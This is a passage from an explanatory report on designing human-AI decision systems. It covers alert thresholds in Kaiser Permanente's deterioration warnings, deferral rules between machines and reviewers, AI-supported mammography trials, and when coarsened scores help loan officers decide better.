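Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization, decided how much work its clinicians could accept before it switched on its alerts. Its system looks for patients who are likely to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) describes the pilot at two hospitals in Northern California. The alert threshold was an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours. At that threshold, clinicians would have to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which they considered acceptable, but the system would catch only 25% of the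 patients who deteriorated.

The planning was unusually explicit about workload. One working group was responsible for weighing the threshold against its effect on clinicians' work, and the launch checklist included an acceptable number of alerts per day. For two weeks before the launch, a few physician leaders received the alerts by phone and could see which kinds of patients would trigger them.

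Kaiser then extended the program to its 19 other hospitals in the region. It removed the scores from ward staff's screens and had a team of remote nurses handle the alerts first, as *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* explains. A remote nurse reviews the patient's records after each alert and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if someone needs to see the patient. The rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients, assesses the patient and calls the physician.

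*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 8% threshold produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations. The pilot's hit rate may have been lower partly because it updated scores every six hours instead of every hour. Kaiser Permanente puts the total at more than 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or about two a day per hospital.

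The program reached the 19 hospitals at different times, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who crossed the threshold at hospitals that had the program with patients who crossed it at hospitals that did not have it yet. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so the attention given to flagged patients does not seem to have harmed the others. The program was still running when Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) described its nurses' work.

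### Was it the threshold?

Kaiser's alerts were manageable and its patients did better, but several things besides the threshold could explain that.

| | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | Kaiser Permanente |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks for | Sepsis | Sepsis | Death on the ward or unplanned transfer to intensive care |
| Threshold | Score of 6 | Score of 14 to 37, depending on the site | 8% risk within 12 hours |
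| Area under the ROC curve | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Hit rate | 33% | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 49% |
| Alert volume | 18% of hospitalized patients | 21 to 35 alerts per case within 12 hours | One new alert a day per 35 patients |
| Deaths within 30 days of an alert | Not tested | Not tested | 15.8%, against 20.4% without the program |

Kaiser's model predicted a different outcome and discriminated far better than Epic's first version. Kaiser also paid for dedicated nurses and trained staff at every hospital. The Epic studies measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, not whether patients survived, so they do not show that Epic's alerts helped patients less than Kaiser's did.

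The Kaiser study cannot show that 8% was the right threshold, even for Kaiser. It applied the same threshold to both groups of patients, so it compared the whole program with no program. A threshold of 5% or 12% might have saved more lives.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. Hospitals did not join the program in a fully random order, and Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatment or monitoring to explain the lower death rate. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture could have caused it. But the software alone was probably not enough. They cite an earlier study in which a hospital automated a standard warning score and front-line nurses largely ignored it. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change.

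### Putting a reviewer in between

Because Kaiser's remote nurses screen alerts, the software can keep a fairly sensitive threshold without sending every alert to the ward. In the worked case, if the operator with a d′ of 1.5 reviews the machine's 87 alerts and forwards only those that still look real, the ward receives about 54, and 25% of them are right instead of 16%. The reviewer also wrongly stops a few real cases.

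The reviewer still has to read all 87, so the arrangement mostly moves work rather than removing it. This is worthwhile if reading a chart takes less time than examining a patient, or if interruptions on the ward are themselves harmful.

A shared team also handles uneven demand better. A hospital that averages two alerts a day will often have none and sometimes have five, so a nurse hired just to read them would usually be idle and occasionally overwhelmed. If alerts at different hospitals are independent, the daily total for all 21 will usually be within about 15% of its average of 44. Kaiser can spread the cost of such a team over its whole network, but Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals could not afford one.

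Reviewers need time to check an alert and evidence beyond the alert itself. Kaiser's alerts come up to 12 hours ahead, which leaves plenty of time to read the patient's chart, and the chart contains information that a single score cannot convey. Omnilert's reviewer at Kenwood had little time and little other evidence.

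## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should it hand to a person?

Kaiser's remote nurses read every alert, even the clear-cut ones. A system can save some of that work by deciding the clear cases itself and handing only the doubtful ones to a person. Engineers call this *deferral*. The designer has to work out which cases a person would decide better than the system, and whether the improvement justifies the person's time.

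### Two thresholds with a band between them

The simplest form of deferral uses two thresholds. The machine decides "no" below the lower one and "yes" at or above the upper one, and a person decides everything in between. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, look for the best pair of thresholds for a fixed review budget. They assume the machine's scores are calibrated and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

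If all errors count equally, a machine deciding a case that has probability *p* of being positive will be wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. A perfect review removes that risk, so the cases most worth reviewing are those with *p* closest to 0.5. Widening the review band around 0.5 adds cases that the machine was more likely to get right, so each extra review prevents fewer errors on average than the one before.

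When the two errors have different costs, the band moves. A perfect review is worth having if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, which gives

lower threshold = cost of a review / C(miss)

upper threshold = 1 − cost of a review / C(false alarm)

The table applies this to the worked case, counting a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as 20.

| Cost of one review | Machine decides "no" below | Machine decides "yes" from | Cases handed over | Harm from the machine's own errors |
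| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 90% | 394 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 75% | 235 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 50% | 141 | 77 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | none | 188.5 |

The bands surround the cost-rule threshold of 4.8%, not 50%, so most of the cases that reach the reviewer are harmless.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters a great deal. Suppose each review costs half a unit and the reviewer is the operator from earlier sections, with a d′ of 1.5, who knows only that the case fell inside the band. This operator misses 1.4 of the 13 real cases handed over and raises 50 false alarms. The total cost, including reviews, is 226, compared with 147 for a perfect reviewer and 188.5 with no reviewer. The operator makes better decisions than the machine on these cases, but the improvement is worth only about a quarter of a unit per case, half the cost of a review.

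### When the person struggles with the same cases

A low-confidence score means that the machine is likely to be wrong. It doesn't mean that a person is likely to be right. A blurred photograph may defeat both of them, while a person may easily recognise something that the machine gets wrong with fairly high confidence. Here is an invented example with 100 cases of each kind:

| Kind of case | Machine is right | Person is right |
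| --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred image | 55 | 55 |
| Clear image of unfamiliar equipment | 70 | 95 |
| Clear image of familiar equipment | 98 | 96 |

If the person has time for only 100 cases, a rule based on the machine's confidence hands over the blurred images. This gains nothing and leaves 223 of the 300 decisions right. Handing over the unfamiliar-equipment cases instead raises the number of right decisions to 248.

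*Learned deferral* is meant to find such cases by predicting whether the machine or a person will do better. It needs past cases for which the developers know both the correct answer and what a person decided. Muric and Minton recount that Mozannar and Sontag introduced a method in 2020 that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Training can then focus on the cases the classifier will keep, with some loss of accuracy on those that people handle well. Later researchers extended the idea to choosing among several experts. Finding the best combination of classifier and deferral rule is computationally very hard in general, even for simple classifiers.

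Most of these methods treat the person's accuracy on a given case as fixed. In practice it can change with what the machine displays, how hard the person tries, and what the person infers from being handed the case.

### Measuring accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) allows for these responses by measuring a single curve. For a yes-or-no question, let *x* be the machine's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. The curve V(*x*) is the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing *x*. It already reflects the effects of any private knowledge, laziness or misplaced trust, so the designer doesn't need a separate theory of each.

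A machine deciding alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule for dividing the work is therefore:

automate when max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > V(*x*)

If people who see a probability of 0.8 decide correctly 75% of the time, the machine should decide those cases, because it would be right 80% of the time. People should decide the cases where they see 0.5 if they are right 62% of the time, because the machine would be right only 50% of the time.

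An operator who used the machine's output perfectly would never fall below the machine's accuracy, since copying it is always an option. With such an operator, this rule would never automate anything. The benefit of automation here comes entirely from people's mistakes in combining the machine's output with their own evidence. (Saving their time is a separate benefit.)

The shape of the curve also determines how much of the machine's output people should see. Suppose half of the cases score 0.5 and half score 0.9, and people are right 60% of the time when they see 0.5 and 84% of the time when they see 0.9. Showing the exact scores then makes people right 72% of the time on average. The machine could instead show the average score, 0.7, for every case. This helps if people who see 0.7 are right more than 72% of the time, and does harm if they are right less often.

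In general, showing the exact score is best if V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If the curve bulges upwards, as it can when a confident score makes people stop checking, it may be better to merge some scores. Once the designer knows V and how often each score occurs, they can predict the accuracy of any such policy without trying it. The same approach works for other goals, such as reducing the harm from errors, if V measures that goal.

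### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. The machine was GPT-4o, without internet access and with recalibrated probabilities. Participants recruited online could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI where it was unsure, and worse where its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The measured curve was roughly convex, so the best policy was to automate those confident cases and show people the exact probability for the rest.

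The second stage tested five policies on new participants that September. The predictions come from the first stage.

| Cases that people decided | What they saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability from 0.33 to 0.69 | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Probability from 0.40 to 0.67 | Only the average for these cases, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| All | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
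| All | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| All | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, even though people in the first stage had never worked under four of these policies.

Dividing the cases between the AI and people helped, but showing people the AI's probability for the cases they handled added almost nothing. The first two policies differed by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. People's accuracy changed little across the doubtful range, so knowing whether a statement scored 0.45 or 0.60 helped them little. The best policy also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as taking no time.

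Participants did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but were not overconfident. Amateurs and professionals may therefore need different remedies for disuse, even though their behavior would look the same to an observer.

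### When the curve would mislead

All these predictions assume that V depends only on the probability people see, not on the policy that produced it. Someone told "0.7" must do equally well whether every such case scored exactly 0.7 or the machine merged cases scoring 0.5 with cases scoring 0.9. This can hold even if people are lazy or overconfident, as long as they respond the same way to the same number.

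The assumption fails when people and the machine have much the same evidence. Suppose they have exactly the same evidence. If the machine gives a case 0.5 because the evidence is balanced, the person can only guess. But if 0.5 is the average of cases the machine scores 1 (certainly yes) and cases it scores 0 (certainly no), the person will get every one right.

A mild version of this problem explains the largest error in the table. The prediction for people without AI help came from their accuracy on statements that scored about 0.65, which are fairly hard for the AI. In the test, people also judged statements that were easy for the AI, which tended to be a little easier for them too. The effect was small because participants could look things up and GPT-4o could not. It could be much larger for a radiologist looking at the same image as the software.

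The assumption can also fail if people react differently to the words "likely true" than to an equivalent probability, or if their skills change over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could explain some of that drop, but if deferral weakens people's skills, a curve measured at the start will increasingly overstate their performance.

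### What changes when the machine improves

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, and gave it web access. They kept the people's curve from 2024 and replaced only the distribution of scores.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the machine's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
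| Best mix | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share handed to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mix beats the newer model alone by only about 0.4 points. People would have to check roughly 35 statements to prevent one error, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. At the pace of the first stage, those 35 checks would take nearly half an hour. That probably isn't worthwhile for most fact-checking, though it depends on how serious an error would be.

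This is an estimate rather than the result of a new experiment, and people might respond differently to a model they know to be better. The newer model's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Neither point changes the direction of the result. As the machine improves, fewer cases fall in the range where people do better, and most of those are near the edges of that range, where people are only slightly better.

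### Breast screening

The largest field tests of dividing cases between software and people come from breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software therefore never cleared a woman by itself, and its threshold only determined how many radiologists read her mammogram.

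The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with double reading, and that the reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

The final results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last screening). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's goal was only to show that the AI group's rate was not more than 20% higher, and it met that goal. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the false alarm rate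 was 1.5% in both groups.

These are good results, especially with so much less reading. But although screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, it reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks.

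Germany's PRAIM study used two thresholds. Its software tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal", and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these most suspicious examinations to be clear, the software showed an alert prompting a second look. It did not mark the examinations in between. Radiologists still read every examination, and they saw safety-net alerts only after forming their own view, which should limit automation bias.

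Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared about 261,000 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the software with 201,000 whose radiologists did not use it. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women in the software group had to come back for further tests. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations tagged normal, so the size of the benefit depends on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

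The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers they found among the 155,000 examinations tagged normal in the software group. In finding those cancers, they recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer, or 94 for each cancer. Leaving aside the cost of reading, having people check these examinations makes sense only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall.

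That figure probably makes automation look too attractive. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,000 examinations with the same tag. That is nearly twice the rate, with about 45 needless recalls per cancer. Chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could explain the gap. But the tag may also have made radiologists less careful, in which case there were more than 20 cancers to find.

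Other researchers are testing designs that remove more of the human reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that used past scans to estimate what would happen if radiologists read only those the AI rated high-risk. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. According to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026), a British trial of 700,000 women is now testing whether software can replace the second reader.

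### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

A second reader is useful partly because they haven't seen the first reader's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a person and an AI system. The two judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

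The researchers simulated this arrangement with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than the independence.

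On average, a person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13.

| | Person who receives the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Disagreements settled correctly, of 34 | 17.5 | 21 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right, the tie-breaker reached its answer twice as often, because the tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend.

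However, always siding with the AI would also settle 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. On these averages, two people and an AI system were no more accurate than the AI alone, although results varied between datasets. If tie-breakers had been right 71% of the time in both kinds of disagreement, they would have settled 24 correctly, and the group would have been 3 points more accurate than the AI. They did worse than that because they often made mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

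### The limit that shared errors set

Shared errors limit the other designs as well. In a two-threshold system, a confident mistake by the machine never reaches a person. With a tie-breaker, a case doesn't get a second look if the first person makes the same mistake as the machine. Learned deferral can choose the better decision maker for each case, but that doesn't help when both are wrong.

Shared errors limit how much accuracy can be gained by dividing cases between a person and a machine. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and an ideal rule always picks the right answer when either of them has it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so the rule could reach 96%. If three quarters of each one's errors are shared, both are wrong in 15% of cases, so the rule could reach only 85%. Real rules do worse because they sometimes pick the wrong answer when the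 other one is right.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that once a person's errors overlap enough with an AI's, no rule based on their two answers and stated confidence can beat the better partner. They cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. It helps if the person has different evidence from the AI, such as a conversation with the patient.

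### Should a person decide what a machine decides better?

Under the rules above, a machine should decide if it is more accurate than a person. The main argument for involving a person anyway is accountability. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A person may also notice a new kind of failure that past data could not reveal. Some decisions also have no agreed correct answer. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh a defendant's liberty against the risk of another crime, so a machine that predicts rearrest more accurately does not necessarily make a better decision.

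Human involvement can also harm people if it makes decisions worse. If people made every decision with GPT-5.6 Sol's help, they would make an estimated 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than if the model decided. In medical diagnosis, errors like these would harm patients. Somebody can also be accountable without deciding each case. A hospital can answer for the threshold it chose, and a person can hear appeals.

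This reply seems right where the correct answer is clear and the person has no information that the machine lacks. A reviewer who only approves the machine's decisions takes the blame for errors without preventing many of them. The reply is weaker where the person has separate evidence or where people disagree about what the decision should achieve. Berger and colleagues' design offers a compromise for such cases, because at least one person has independently reached every final decision. However, it saves no labour compared with having one person decide.

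Full automation also makes the machine's misses harder to find. The usual safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the automated cases, but this works poorly when the condition being looked for is rare. In PRAIM, checking 1% of the examinations tagged normal in the software group would have meant reading about 1,500 mammograms and probably finding no cancer. A screening programme that stopped reading the examinations tagged normal would have to learn about its misses from the interval cancers that appeared over the following years.

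## Should the operator see a score, a graded warning or a yes-or-no recommendation?

When a case goes to a person, somebody has to decide how much of the machine's output to show them. The fullest option is the score itself. The alternative is *coarsening*, which means replacing the score with a few categories, such as "low, medium or high risk" or a plain yes or no.

An operator who uses information perfectly should always get the score, because having less information can't help them. In the worked case, the operator with a d′ of 1.5 and independent evidence could reach a total cost of 155 with only an alert, about 138 with three well-chosen levels, and 127 with the exact score. But in one experiment, professional lenders made better decisions when they saw less information.

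### How hiding detail can help

Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and the software already accounts for everything the officer can see. The officer should follow the software's score, but instead averages it with their own estimate. If the officer gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying and the software gives 55%, the average is 47.5%, and the officer wrongly refuses the loan. If the software gives 85%, the average is 62.5%, and the officer approves the loan.

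Now suppose that half of the applicants who score above 50% score 55% and half score 85%, and the software reports only that the score is above 50%. The officer reasonably takes this to mean 70%, averages it with 40%, and approves both groups. Withholding the exact score has corrected the mistake on applicants who score 55% without changing the decision on those who score 85%.

Where the cut is placed matters a great deal. The table shows what this officer decides if scores of 15%, 35%, 55% and 85% are equally common.

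| What the officer sees | Score of 15% | Score of 35% | Score of 55% | Score of 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) | Approve |
| Above or below 30% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (wrong) |
| Above or below 50% | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Above or below 70% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (wrong) | Approve |

With the threshold at 30%, so many weak applicants get a "yes" that the recommendation no longer gives the officer enough reason to approve even the strongest applicants.

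Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) generalize the argument in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They merge scores at which a biased operator and an ideal one would act differently with neighbouring scores at which both would act correctly. They prove that some two-category message always beats the exact score if the designer knows the operator's own impression of the case. The proof covers a wide range of biases, as long as a higher score never makes the operator think repayment less likely.

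Designers usually don't know the operator's own impression of a case, so coarsening the score can also do harm. An officer who gives the applicant only a 20% chance would approve after seeing a score of 85%, because the average is 52.5%. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the average is 45% and the officer refuses. Moving the cutoff changes both which cases get a "yes" and who follows the advice, since a "yes" from a stricter cutoff is stronger evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cutoff is usually close to the one the machine would use if it decided alone. This holds if small changes to the cutoff hardly affect who follows the advice, and if the cases where people follow it resemble the rest. Whether that cutoff works better than the exact score still depends on how many operators hold moderate rather than strong views, which designers can learn only from a trial.

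In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) works out when hiding detail lets a biased reader do as well as an ideal one. Each category must be "safe", meaning that the biased reader takes the best action on seeing it, and "lossless", meaning that the merging discards nothing of value. The 50% cut passes both tests for the officer with the 40% impression, but it isn't safe for the officer with the 20% impression. Braghieri also finds that biased reading is hardest to correct in decisions where information is most valuable.

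### The loan experiment

In autumn 2024, 149 US loan specialists who averaged 12 years in the field each judged 50 past applications to the lender Home Credit. They saw a short summary with the applicant's income, age, time in their job and three credit scores, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI model had the same information. Each specialist used five displays in random order, judging ten applications with each.

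| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI output | 67.8% |
| AI's exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Both errors cost the same here, so a machine deciding alone would use a cut of 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that this cut would do best. It beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, or by about 3 after adjusting for which applications each specialist received. Decisions were also about 7% faster. The improvement came mainly from specialists approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused. They tended to follow the message when they put the chance of repayment between roughly 40% and 90%, and to overrule it when their estimate fell outside that range.

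These gains are useful and the change takes almost no effort, but the specialists were still far from good. Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and copying the AI 82%. A lender who could automate decisions like these would gain about three times as much from that as from replacing the exact score with the 50% cut, so coarsening is for cases where law or policy requires a person to decide.

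Yes-or-no recommendations don't prevent disuse either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21. The AI's recommendations were right 76.3% of the time, but seeing them raised people's accuracy only from 61.8% to 66.2%. Even with the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI.

Letting operators choose their own display might not help much. At the end of the loan experiment, 69 specialists chose the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI at all. Half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no message chose the exact probability. However, each specialist made only ten decisions with each display, so which one they did best with was partly luck. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from a simulation that fitting the cut to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points and move 45% of them away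 from the 50% cut. They registered a further experiment to test personalised cuts (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*).

### What does the operator know that the machine doesn't?

The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues also underused the AI. But when they had to decide every case, showing them the exact probability was the best policy in theory, and showing three levels did about as well in practice. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these results differ from the loan specialists' because the fact-checkers could search the web, which the AI could not. The loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so their departures from its advice were mistakes on average.

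When operators have evidence of their own, the right decision for a given score can depend on that evidence. Modest evidence to the contrary should outweigh a score of 55% but not one of 95%. An operator who sees only "yes" can't tell whether the score was 55% or 95%.

For the worked case, the table gives the total cost for three operators with a d′ of 1.5 when the machine either shows its score or alerts at the machine-alone threshold.

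| Operator | Sees the exact score | Sees only an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has independent evidence and weighs the machine's output ideally | 127 | 155 |
| Has independent evidence but gives the machine's output half the ideal weight | 145 | 178 |
| Has no information the machine lacks, but treats their own view as independent | 207 | 191 |

The operator in the middle row underweights the score but still does much better with it than without it, so underweighting alone is not a reason to hide a score. The display should become coarser when operators' own views add little to the score but they act on those views anyway. A designer can check this by comparing past cases with the same score to see whether the ones that worried the operator turned out worse. If they did, the operator knows something useful and should probably see the score. If not, a yes-or-no message is likely to be better,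 and automation may be better still.

The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and the fact-checking study didn't test a two-category display. Dreyfuss and Hoong have said they are running further experiments in which people have private information, which would test the rule more directly.

Saving the operator's time can be another reason to show less detail than a score. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a person who can either act at once or spend time on a closer review. In this model, the best advice is coarse and directs review to the right cases, even if that means grouping scores from both sides of the cutoff for action. With a cutoff of 50%, for example, the message "check this one" could cover scores of both 45% and 55%, since both deserve a second look.

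### When a calibrated score misleads

Even an accurate score can lead a sensible operator to make bad decisions. Suppose software estimates that each of 200 patients has either a 40% or a 60% chance of having a disease. The treatment is harsh, so it is worth giving only to patients whose chance is above 70%. The doctor also examines the patients and is worried about some of them.

| Software's score | Doctor is not worried | Doctor is worried |
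| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 24 of 80 are ill (30%) | 16 of 20 are ill (80%) |
| 60% | 27 of 50 are ill (54%) | 33 of 50 are ill (66%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients who score 40% are ill, as are 60 of the 100 who score 60%. The doctor's worry is also informative. Of the patients who worry the doctor, 70% are ill, compared with 39% of the others. Yet the only group worth treating is the patients who worry the doctor and have the lower score.

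This could happen if the doctor's worry about a low-scoring patient usually comes from something the software has no data on, such as the patient's colour. Worry about a high-scoring patient might come mostly from the same blood test that raised the score, and so add little information. A doctor who treats more readily when the score is higher will never find the best policy. Treating only the worrying patients who score 60% does more harm than good, and treating all the worrying patients does as much harm as good.

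In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that cases like this exist even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. They call the missing property *human alignment*, which means that the true probability never falls when the machine's score or the operator's own confidence rises, as long as the other doesn't fall. It can be achieved by calibrating the score separately for each level of the operator's confidence. In the example, the software would then show 80% for the worrying patients it had scored at 40%, and 66% for those it had scored at 60%.

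The researchers also looked at existing data from 471 people who did four tasks with AI advice, such as dating paintings and recognising cities. People became more confident of an answer whenever the AI was more confident of it, whatever they had thought before. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only in the city task, where the AI's scores were almost perfectly aligned with people's own confidence. The four tasks differed in many other ways, so the data can't establish that this alignment caused the better performance.

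*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a better test, which used a card game. The researchers recruited 703 people, about 300 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the scores. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's calibrated probability of red and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards gave a misleading impression of the pile that was closer to the AI's figure than to the truth.

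When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. That probably overstates the effect of alignment, because choosing different cards also changed how often players and the AI disagreed, and the AI can only correct people who disagree with it.

The fairer comparison is with a fourth group, who saw cards chosen in the same misleading way but received realigned scores. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the share of best final guesses rose by about 2 percentage points. Realignment may do more with better data, but the measured benefit so far is small. Realignment also requires operators to record their own view before they see the score, and enough past cases to recalibrate for each level of confidence. According to the theory in *Learning to Decide with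 AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), perfect alignment also makes the best way of combining the two opinions faster to learn.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels, such as "safe", "warning" and "danger". It should help busy people most, because they can respond immediately to "danger" but finish what they are doing after a "warning". Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it works.

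*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews several studies of graded warnings. In one driving simulator, people drove better when the warning grew louder with urgency than when every warning was equally loud, partly because the uniform alarm made them react too abruptly. People using a cockpit display also made more accurate decisions with graded alerts, especially under a high workload. Another study found that graded alerts improved decisions only when the system was prone to false alarms, and some found no benefit.

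Swanson suggests that the results may differ because researchers put the cuts in different places. In her own experiment, people searched for an abnormal "cell" among distorted shapes with the help of an aid. All the aids had a d′ of 2. One always answered yes or no and was right 84% of the time. The other three could also answer "uncertain", and their yes-or-no answers were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time. The bell-curve formula implies that they were uncertain about roughly a fifth, two fifths and half of the cases, respectively. The 96% aid was no better a detector than the 84% aid. It was right more often because it left the hardest half of the cases to the operator. All the aids improved people's detection. The graded ones seemed to help slightly more, but the difference could have been chance.

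The best kind of alarm may also depend on how accurate the aid is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) had people search subway passengers' bags with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The aid gave either a plain "danger" or "safe" or one of four graded levels. With the plain alarm, people got steadily better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones (measured by d′) as the aid became more reliable, but with the four-level alarm, their d′ rose between 70% and 80% reliability and fell at 90%. The researchers recommend graded alarms for a mediocre aid and plain ones for a very good aid, perhaps with a system that switches between them as the aid's reliability changes.

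That advice is plausible, since a very accurate detector leaves fewer doubtful cases for the middle levels. But only 18 people provided usable data, six at each level of reliability, so the fall between 80% and 90% comes from comparing two different groups of six. Operators would also have to relearn what the alarms mean each time the system switched, which this experiment didn't test.

### Confidence in words and in numbers

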